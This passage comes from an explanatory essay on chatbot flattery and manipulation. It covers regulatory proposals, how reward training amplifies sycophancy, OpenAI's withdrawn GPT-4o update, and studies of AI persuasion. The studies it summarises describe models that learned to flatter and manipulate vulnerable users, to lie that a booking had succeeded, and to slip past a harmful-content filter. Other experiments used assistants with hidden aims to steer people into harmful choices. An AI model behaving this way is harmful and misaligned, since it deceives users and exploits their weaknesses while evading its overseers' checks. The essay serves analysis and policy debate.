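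- Authorities and approved researchers should have better access to data on how companies train chatbots, how people use them and how they make money.
- Companies should label commercially influenced content, and the law should ban advertising disguised as an answer.
- Users should be able to see, contest and refuse commercial use of what a chatbot infers about their health, politics or finances.
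- Minors should have a dedicated mode with limited time and no persistent memory of past conversations.

The experts also ask for AI education from primary school onwards and a code of conduct for candidates and parties before the 2027 presidential election. They don't propose a general ban on chatbots. Their proposals are not yet law and, according to KultureGeek, would require new legislation and regulations, as well as coordination at European level.

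The proposal to switch off flattery works better for some products than for others. A company can disable a feature that makes a companion chatbot say it missed the user, but there may be no setting that turns off flattery a model learned in training. With GPT-4o, OpenAI ended up restoring an older model. Vidal's *IA générative* reports that the experts want to curb flattery from the design of the models onwards. If "design" includes the choice of reward signals, the proposal addresses the cause of learned flattery. But "design" then covers both a decision to make a chatbot flatter users and a decision about ratings that unexpectedly had that result.

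Independent testing avoids the problem because evaluators can measure flattery without knowing where it came from. Checks after major changes would also have been relevant to GPT-4o, whose flattery began with an update. Access to training and monetisation data could then help establish what the company had chosen.

### A technical tendency or a commercial choice

A companion chatbot might learn to tell people that their friends don't really understand them, because users who hear this talk for longer, even though nobody at the company wrote the line or asked for it. Under Atleson's approach, the company should have monitored the chatbot's effects and may be responsible for where it steers people, whether or not the steering was deliberate. Under the European guidelines, it would matter whether the behaviour was incidental and what the company had done to prevent it. The American attorneys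 general describe how a model learns such behaviour but call it by a term for deliberate designs. The French experts would treat the suggestion of an exclusive relationship as a feature that the company should have switched off.

A company could object that calling all of this "built in" confuses a technical tendency with a commercial choice. Training on human ratings can make a chatbot flatter users even when its developer earns nothing from longer conversations. That developer needs better ratings and tests, while one that deliberately profits from loneliness may deserve a fine. If officials use one phrase for both, they may accuse the first developer of planning something it tried to avoid, and they may let the second excuse its business plan as a known weakness of the technology.

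Some public remarks are open to this objection. Raphaël Gaillard, one of the French co-chairs, told the news agency AFP that such a system is always available and that its only intention is to keep people online (Boursorama, *IA générative*, 2026). That may be true of a companion trained to lengthen conversations, but not of GPT-4o, if OpenAI's account is right. Lui Magazine's *Édito IA* (2026) goes further and calls flattery a business model. CIANum is more cautious in the experts' own list of contents, describing the business models of generative AI as still under construction and advertising as a development to watch.

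Flattery can also either help or hurt a company's profits. It may keep a lonely user talking, but a customer who loses money after cheerful loan advice may leave and warn other people. A regulator therefore needs more than a plausible motive to show that a company chose flattery for profit. Internal targets for conversation length would be better evidence, as would proof that staff released the model even though they had seen in a test that flattery made conversations longer.

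But a tendency can become a choice over time. A developer may be surprised when a reward signal first produces flattery, but once staff know about it, they decide whether to delay a release, change the signal or accept the flattery. OpenAI published its explanation of the GPT-4o episode months before the attorneys general wrote their letter, so by December 2025 no large developer could plausibly claim that the risk was unknown. "Built in" is a reasonable description of a known tendency that a company could reduce but doesn't, even if nobody wanted it at first.

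This reply would be weaker if every practical way of training a chatbot left some flattery behind, because a developer could then only reduce the flattery or withhold the product. Officials would have to say how much flattery is acceptable in which products, since undeserved praise for a holiday poem does less damage than the same praise for a plan to stop taking medication.

The officials' aim also matters. To require tests, demand a correction or have a dangerous model withdrawn, they don't need to know whether the flattery was planned, because the user faces the same risk either way. They have more reason to find out if they want to punish a company or accuse it of deceiving people. Calling learned flattery a dark pattern is therefore riskier than calling it a defect, because "dark pattern" implies something about the company's conduct that officials may later have to prove.

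Much of that proof would have to come from the company's own records. The European exception for incidental effects sensibly takes the company's precautions into account. A company that tested for flattery and kept the results can offer them as evidence, which a company that never tested can't do.

An operator may be in a harder position because it rents a model from another company and may know little about how that company trained it. The European ban applies to providers and deployers, each within its own responsibilities. A small lender can't inspect the reward signal behind its chatbot, but it can read a sample of conversations, check whether the chatbot plays down repayment costs, and stop using it if it does.

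## How training can produce manipulation that nobody asked for

A lender's chatbot may play down repayment costs because it imitates its training text, or because training rewarded it when borrowers approved of such answers. Both can be true, because reward mostly strengthens behaviour that a model already shows occasionally.

### Imitation of manipulative text

The internet text used in pre-training includes sales scripts, fraudsters' emails and novels about seducers. To predict such passages well, a model has to learn how the manipulation proceeds, including what a manipulator tends to say after a refusal. When a later conversation resembles one of these passages, the model can continue it in a similar way.

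The next stage, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, can teach the model further habits. At companies such as OpenAI, existing models write some of these answers, so a new model could copy flattery from an older one.

Researchers can trace a habit to a stage of training only if the developer publishes the model as it stood after each stage. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers had done this. They tested whether each model dropped correct answers when a user objected, adopted users' opinions, and validated people who asked for personal advice. On the advice test, average scores rose from between 41% and 53% before fine-tuning to between 75% and 84% after it. Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then changed those scores by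 at most four percentage points. It raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average.

These results count against the common view that human approval is the main cause of sycophancy. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a company keeps training a large model on its users' clicks, because the preference training in these three models used prepared pairs of answers. Neither explanation fits well with the rise in OLMo 3's score for adopting users' opinions, from 82% to 94%, after a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check.

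Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the stage of training at which sycophancy arises depends on the kind of sycophancy. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models from five families. When the prompt contained somebody's claim about the answer, even the base models leaned towards it, and more so if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When a user merely objected after the model had answered, base models mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained version gave up its answers more often than its base model did.

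Results for base models under pressure differed between the two studies. Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned correct answers 59% to 78% of the time. But their simulated users escalated to appeals to authority and citations, while Yao and colleagues used only a simple objection. Post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, so the results of Yao and colleagues don't show that the models learned to give in from human approval. Given both studies, a developer is unlikely to get rid of flattery just by ignoring users' ratings.

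### What the reward formula leaves out

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the usual objective of RLHF in a form equivalent to this:

maximise  E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

- x is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, and y is a reply.
- π, called the policy, is the model in training, described by the probability it gives to each possible reply. π₀ is the starting model.
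- r(x, y) is the reward, the score that reply y receives after prompt x.
- E is the expected value, here the average score over the replies that π would give.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is zero if they are the same.
- β sets the strength of optimisation. A larger β makes the penalty for moving away smaller. (Many other authors use β for the penalty's weight itself, so that a larger β has the opposite effect.)

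The formula uses a reply's score, regardless of the reason for it. Suppose one borrower gives a reply 0.9 because its arithmetic is right, and another gives a different reply 0.9 because a false statement about fees calmed her down. Training treats the two replies as equally good. The KL penalty doesn't distinguish between them either. It limits every change to the model, including changes towards honesty, so it protects users only to the extent that the starting model was already honest.

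When a second model supplies the reward, it is often a Bradley–Terry model. This model gives each reply y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the probability that a rater prefers y to another reply y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the larger the gap, the more likely the rater is to choose the reply with the higher score. If raters tend to choose replies that agree with them, the learned score will tend to favour agreement.

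The formula has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z

Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(β·r), a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score r, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to one. Shapira and colleagues use this to prove that training increases agreement with users' false beliefs exactly when agreement is positively correlated with that factor among the starting model's replies. When optimisation is weak, this means that replies agreeing with the user score higher on average than replies correcting them. When it is strong, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can be enough, even if agreeing replies score lower on average.

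The size of the change also depends on the starting model, because the reward has much more to amplify in a model that has learned flattery from its training text than in one that almost never agrees with a false belief. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. This is compatible with the small effects that Yang and colleagues found, because the proof shows when sycophancy will grow but not that the growth must be large.

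### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 98% of a chatbot's users rate honest replies at 0.70 and flattering ones at 0.50. The other 2%, who are vulnerable to flattery, rate honest replies at 0.60 and flattering ones at 0.95.

| What the chatbot does | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.698 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.509 |
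| Flatters only the vulnerable users | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.705 |

The last average is 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.705. Training discourages flattering everyone, because that would lower the chatbot's score by more than a quarter, but it favours recognising the vulnerable users and flattering only them. The average then rises by 0.007, which a company could easily take for a slight improvement. Someone who read 100 random conversations would find about two with vulnerable users.

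Flattery gains 0.35 with a vulnerable user and loses 0.20 with anyone else, so it produces a net gain on average whenever the chance that a user is vulnerable exceeds 0.20/0.55, or about 36%. The model will therefore also flatter some users who aren't vulnerable.

The KL penalty only slows this down. Suppose the starting model flatters in 10% of its replies and can distinguish vulnerable users from everyone else. With β = 10, the exact solution raises flattery of vulnerable users to about 79% of replies and lowers it to 1.5% for everyone else. With β = 1, which makes the penalty ten times as heavy, flattery rises to only about 14% for vulnerable users, but it also falls to only 8% for everyone else.

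### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that this can happen in an actual model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They trained the model on these, collected new conversations and repeated the process. The experiments had four settings:

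- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted to do things such as drink, gamble or steal, and gave high ratings for support. The model learned to encourage them. It told one simulated pharmacist that taking medication from her workplace to sell for gambling money was reasonable.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, and users tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of it.
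- In advice conversations, users were unsure about a risky step, such as trying online bingo. Those who took it had a good experience and could give higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, even extreme ones.

Before this training, the model had behaved almost entirely properly, apart from some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The booking result is slightly harder to interpret than the others because the tool's error message also included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error, which may have made it easier for the model to learn to steer people away.

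The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable to manipulation. Notes about each user, similar to a chatbot's memory of past conversations, described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the vast majority of users appropriately.

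A note that calls someone gullible makes vulnerable users easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues also tried other cues, with vulnerable users making up half the population. In one version, the groups differed only in whether they liked red or blue, and the model learned to target vulnerable users even faster. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users. We would expect such mistakes given the 36% threshold in the worked example.

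The researchers tried two remedies, and neither worked reliably. They first mixed in ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove conversations it classed as harmful from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage users from booking instead. The filter had trouble detecting this subtler behaviour, so some of it stayed in the training data and continued to be rewarded.

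Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the model's scores were no different from before training. The sycophancy tests used quiz questions and requests for feedback on poems or arguments, which lacked the cues the model had learned to respond to.

The researchers also asked one trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. When the user was a man tempted to take methamphetamine to get through his shifts, its reasoning included a plan to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". This looks like intent in the sense Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2023, because the model appears to plan around its effect on the user. But the prompt had pressed the model to explain its motives in depth, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its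 answer.

### How realistic the simulated users are

No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers decided how vulnerable users would react, so the results don't show how many real users would reward harmful advice. The researchers concede that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail and for risky behaviour to lead to better ratings. The models are also old and small, although the same training had similar effects on Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

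Williams and colleagues answer that a small minority of users who reward manipulation may be enough. The 2% experiment seems to support this, since it needs only a few such users. But in a real product, these users would also have to rate their conversations, and the company would have to train on their ratings without filtering out the bad ones. The experiment shows that manipulation can emerge without instructions, but not how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

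Evidence from real raters is less dramatic. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead people checking answers to factual and programming questions. Models usually have no information about the paid raters who judge them, so they can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot trained on its own users' reactions may have each user's messages and stored memories, which help it tailor its tactics to that person.

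Companies that use such feedback have also found problems with it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving engaging chatbots in commercial use, describes models that predict whether a user will continue a conversation or click thumbs-up. The developers found these models unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users typically clicked thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so the models learned to favour flattery. They also favoured long answers over useful questions.

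After a failed experiment, the developers used the predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers. This probably reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because Shapira and colleagues prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers can also amplify a bias in the scores.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the company began withdrawing it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If 2% of them were vulnerable, as in the invented example, that would be ten million people.

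The updated model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests run before release measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. These tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. Users seemed to like the new model, which persuaded OpenAI to release it.

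The A/B tests had a weakness because the company judged the results partly by the same kind of clicks it had just added to the reward signal. Flattery that earns undeserved approval in training will probably earn it in the tests too. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, a user may give a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan and regret it when the business fails, after the rating has already entered the training data.

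According to OpenAI, a reward signal contributed to the sycophancy. The model flattered users widely rather than targeting particular groups, and OpenAI recognised the problem within days because the flattery was so widespread. A model that flattered only a vulnerable minority would have produced fewer complaints and could have stayed in use much longer.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

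### How much recent models flatter users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the best-known comparison with people, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in *Science*. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% figure covers approval of what users had done or planned to do, not every form of sycophancy.

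In one of the researchers' three sets of material, which had 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48% higher. This probably means 48 percentage points higher, or about 87%, because the article's charts label each model with its difference from the human rate. If the increase is relative, the models' rate would be about 58%. The rate covers only replies that took a clear side, which the median model did on 885 of the questions.

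The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had said yes in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions described in a set of statements, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The team then studied how 2,405 people reacted to flattery. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Those it endorsed rated themselves 25% more in the right, were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Across the three experiments, participants rated the quality of flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher.

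These ratings partly answer the objection about simulated users, because they show real people giving higher scores to replies that agree with them. They also suggest that the worked example may understate the risk to the other 98% of users, since participants' personality and background didn't significantly change how much they preferred the flattering chatbot. In that case, a reward based on approval would favour flattering nearly everyone, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o.

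The experiments did not include a neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people's dislike of a chatbot that criticised them. All the participants were in the United States, and no model was trained on their ratings.

Newer measurements show that sycophancy persists but don't show a steady increase. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares models by release date and finds that every one gave more considerations in favour of the user's position than against it. Models released since 2024 show a slight upward trend, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.136). *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. The increase was statistically reliable but modest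 overall, and concentrated in certain models and kinds of question.

Average scores like these could miss the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. A model that behaves well with 98% of users can get a good score if nothing in the test marks a user as vulnerable. The measurements show that ordinary flattery is common in recent models, but not whether any commercial model has learned to single out vulnerable people.

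### When flattery becomes manipulation

Sycophancy scores don't measure how often a model manipulates people. A chatbot that praises a dull poem may be inaccurate without deceiving the poet about anything important, and some users ask for encouragement and know they are getting it. Clearer cases of manipulation include falsely claiming that a flight is booked, which is deception under almost any definition, and encouraging a dependent user to gamble, which exploits a weakness.

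Much of the flattery that Cheng and colleagues studied lies somewhere in between. The chatbots gave opinions about quarrels, and those opinions were not necessarily false. But participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair" when the models had only echoed the user's view. A person who believes an impartial adviser has judged the quarrel is mistaken about the kind of influence involved. The case for calling this manipulation is therefore stronger than in the example of the lonely widower, who knows that his companion flatters him.

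Flattering people doesn't necessarily change what they do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, chatbots that had been made more sycophantic than usual didn't polarise people's choices, but Cheng and colleagues found clear effects on how people judged their own conflicts. The studies measured different outcomes, so both results may be right. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) and how well they work (efficacy). A sycophancy score measures propensity at most, so it can't show whether flattery affects people.

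### The developer's power to change the reward

Developers can respond that none of this is inevitable, because they choose the reward and can change it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is a penalty on replies that agree with a user's false belief. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, cites a document that describes a reward signal aimed at sycophancy in post-training, so developers have also tried this in practice. Sycophancy can also fall between generations, as Gemini's score did from 2.5 to 3.0, although the audit's figures don't show why.

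Replies that deserve a penalty are hard to recognise. In the invented example, flattering a vulnerable user gains 0.35, so subtracting 0.40 from every flattering reply would remove the incentive. But if the developer's detector catches only 80% of the flattery, the average penalty falls to 0.32 and flattery still gains 0.03. Training then also favours the kinds of flattery that the detector misses. Something similar happened in the booking experiment, where filtering out lies left a model that talked people out of their plans. A false claim about a loan fee is fairly easy to check, but nobody has a reference answer for whether someone should forgive a sister or leave a job.

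Developers can also increase sycophancy by pursuing a goal that looks harmless. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a *Nature* article by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher. According to the article's title, training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. A company that trains a model only to sound friendlier might also teach it to agree with users more, without intending to.

The developer can change the reward, which is a good reason to hold it responsible, but it may not use that power to solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues point out that companies have little incentive to reduce flattery if it makes people more likely to return. Removing thumbs-up clicks from the reward would address one source of the problem but would also discard useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

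A company that keeps training on users' clicks can at least test directly for targeting. Williams and colleagues gave their trained model two versions of a user with the same history and question but different character traits. The model told the user with a dependent personality to take the drug and warned the other against it.

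## What it takes to persuade people at scale

A chatbot that flatters or misleads can only affect people who talk to it. Suppose a campaign group wants a city's residents to vote for a new tram line. It needs a model that argues well, some information about the residents, a way to reach them, and residents who are willing to talk. Any change of mind then has to last until the vote, and the group has to learn what worked before it tries again. Producing arguments with AI costs very little. AI helps less with the other steps, although a company whose chatbot people already use can skip some of them.

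Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told a model to change people's minds. The results show how persuasive chatbots can be when instructed to persuade, but not how often they learn to manipulate people without instructions.

### Tuning a model to argue

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is probably the largest public study of AI persuasion. It reports three experiments that tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid,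 but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and about nine minutes.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. A tenfold increase in pre-training computing power was associated with an extra 1.6 points. Post-training could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between the versions.

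The researchers also tuned models for persuasion. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicted how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This made models with openly available weights 2.3 points more persuasive, but added only about 0.6 points to commercial models. It raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore run a persuasive chatbot without a large company's model or its safeguards. Training models to copy about 9,000 successful conversations made no clear difference.

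Changing the model's instructions took even fewer resources. The researchers tested eight prompts, and the most effective told the model to offer plenty of facts and evidence. With that prompt, the model moved people's opinions 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on long, sympathetic conversations, did worse than the basic prompt.

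Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. The team checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. Another language model did most of the checking, and the team compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March version of GPT-4o received the facts-and-evidence prompt, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would shift people's views by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them wrong.

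The false claims were probably a by-product, because when the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made slightly more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model may run out of reliable facts as it uses more of them in a conversation. An order to persuade with many facts can therefore be enough to make the tram campaign's chatbot produce falsehoods, even if nobody tells it to lie. On Hanna's view this could turn ordered persuasion into manipulation, but on Mills's view only if the persuader knew that the reasons were bad.

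### Debaters, canvassers and the advantage of speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than the skilled people a campaign can already hire. The study used 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The first three of its four experiments covered ten British policy issues. The study measured shifts in opinion relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

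| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching may have helped a little, but the one-point gain could have been due to chance.

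The gap did close when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI normally sent 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and better than the number of accurate claims did (0.75).

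The 37 claims made in a median of 14 minutes were close to the 40 in the imaginary tram debate, and real participants couldn't pick out the false ones either. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, so a fast chatbot may also leave people better informed. That depends on the developer and the operator, because the listener can't check the claims.

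The fourth experiment tested behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. However, people may be more careful with larger sums.

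The typed format favoured the AI, because canvassers couldn't use their voice or presence and nobody could paste in prepared text. All the persuaders were strangers, and a message from a friend might be more persuasive. For campaigns conducted by text, though, AI has clearly made skilled persuasion cheaper. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour to hold one conversation at a time, whereas a single model can hold thousands at once.

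### Knowing people and reaching them

Since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, many people have feared messages that use personal data to exploit each voter's weaknesses. Hackenburg and colleagues tested such personalisation in their 2025 experiments. Depending on the method, the model was given the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, or had also been tuned with data such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Personal data may be more useful for deciding whom to approach than for tailoring messages. The tram campaign would waste effort by approaching people who already support the line, so a list of undecided residents would help it more than a profile of each one.

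Companies that sell advertising combine both uses. The Center for Digital Democracy, an American campaign group that wants stricter rules, describes how in *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report on children and teenagers in California. The report divides the process into six layers: collecting data, profiling people, choosing targets, generating advertisements, interacting with people, and measuring the results. A shoe company might set only a goal, such as more sales. The advertising system then selects an audience, produces several versions of an advertisement, tracks who buys, and adjusts the next round. It may never use a teenager's age, but it can still concentrate on teenagers if they respond most.

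Kopp adds that such systems increasingly judge a person in the moment and then discard the judgement. Privacy laws designed for stored records may not cover this. She also counts seven of nine companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, as confirmed or likely to show ads in AI chats or use chats to target ads elsewhere. Because the count combines both practices, and confirmed cases with likely ones, it doesn't show how many companies place ads in chats.

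Kopp believes that advertising systems learn which appeal works on whom, such as scarcity for one person and social proof for another. This seems to conflict with the small effect of personalisation in the political experiments, but both could be right. An advertising company may have years of browsing and purchases to learn from, while the researchers had a short questionnaire. People may also be easier to persuade about buying shoes than about taxes. Still, Kopp's account describes what advertising systems are built to do, not how much personalisation adds to sales.

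In *Can AI persuade us?*, University of Bath researchers Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan point out that influence campaigns used to need many people to write messages, distribute them and maintain false identities. AI can now do much of this work. They mention accounts linked to an operation in China that used AI to write polarising posts on both sides of the political spectrum. They think that scale, speed and coordination may matter more than the persuasiveness of any single message.

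AI doesn't guarantee access to an audience. Platforms can require people to verify their identity and remove networks of fake accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues expect such barriers to grow as AI improves. They also see a risk that power will pass to the companies that supply the models, because those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. A chatbot provider already has access to its users, which an outside campaign would have to buy or gain by deception.

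### Getting people to talk

Conversation with an AI model can persuade people more than a written message, if they agree to talk. In the 2025 experiments, talking with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The messages still had roughly two-thirds of the effect of conversation. A campaign that can't get people to talk can therefore still post messages, but people have to read them, which the researchers paid their participants to do.

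They had also paid people to take part in the conversations. Although AI can send a million invitations cheaply, few residents would choose to spend 14 minutes discussing trams with a campaign's chatbot, and those who did would probably be unusually interested in the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck in real use.

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice has already agreed to talk. Sabour, Liu and colleagues studied this situation in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), with 233 participants in six groups of about 39. Half of the groups chose between products such as fitness trackers, and the others chose how to handle problems such as a quarrel with a friend. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful product might not exist, might exceed the budget, or might look cheap but require a subscription. Participants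 rated the options before and after talking with an assistant for at least ten turns.

All three assistants ran on GPT-4o and were given the user's personality traits. The first tried to help the user. The second had a hidden aim, and its instructions awarded 100 points for getting the user to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same aim and was also given a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

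In the product choices, participants moved to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the hidden-aim assistant, 60% with the one that also had the list of tactics, and 28% with the helpful assistant. These figures come from the paper's results section; its abstract gives 62% for the hidden-aim assistant and 36% for the helpful one. In the personal problems, the rate was 42% with each of the two hidden-aim assistants and 13% with the helpful one. In the product choices, 13% of participants with the hidden-aim assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. The assistant with the list of tactics made more people suspicious (29%) and was no more effective.

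Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to lead people to harmful choices, but their prompt also made the assistant reason about each user's vulnerabilities. Participants were probably easier to persuade than real customers. They risked nothing because the choices were hypothetical, and because the products had no brand names, they had little to go on except the descriptions and the assistant's advice. But the researchers excluded people with reported mental or physical health conditions, who might have been more vulnerable.

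### How long a change of mind lasts

The shift in people's opinions shrinks over time. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the initial shift remained one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. For the later experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people rated their opinions on policy 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. People who had discussed Save the Children received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

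The fading matters less when people decide right away. A shopper who signs a two-year contract during the conversation is still bound by it after the enthusiasm fades, and the tram campaign could hold its conversations in the last week before the vote. AI also makes it cheap to talk to the same person again, but researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

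### From a million people to a thousand

The success rates of the steps multiply, so a low rate at any step limits the whole campaign. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tram campaign reaches 1,000,000 people. Of these, 5% have a conversation, 4% of those who talk change how they will vote, and half of the changes last until the vote. The result is 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 1,000 lasting changes.

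| What changes | Lasting changes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 |
| The campaign reaches ten million people | 10,000 |
| Only 0.5% of people talk | 100 |
| Half of all people talk | 10,000 |
| The chatbot is twice as persuasive (8%) | 2,000 |
| Only 14% of the changes last | 280 |
| All the changes last | 2,000 |

Under these assumptions, people's willingness to talk limits the campaign most. Doubling any figure doubles the result, but the share of people who talk could in theory rise twentyfold, while the share of changes that last can at most double. Replacing human persuaders with AI could nearly double the persuasion rate if AI kept the advantage it had in the experiments, 12.9 points to 7.3. Reaching more people also helps, but it costs money, and the extra people are likely to be less interested.

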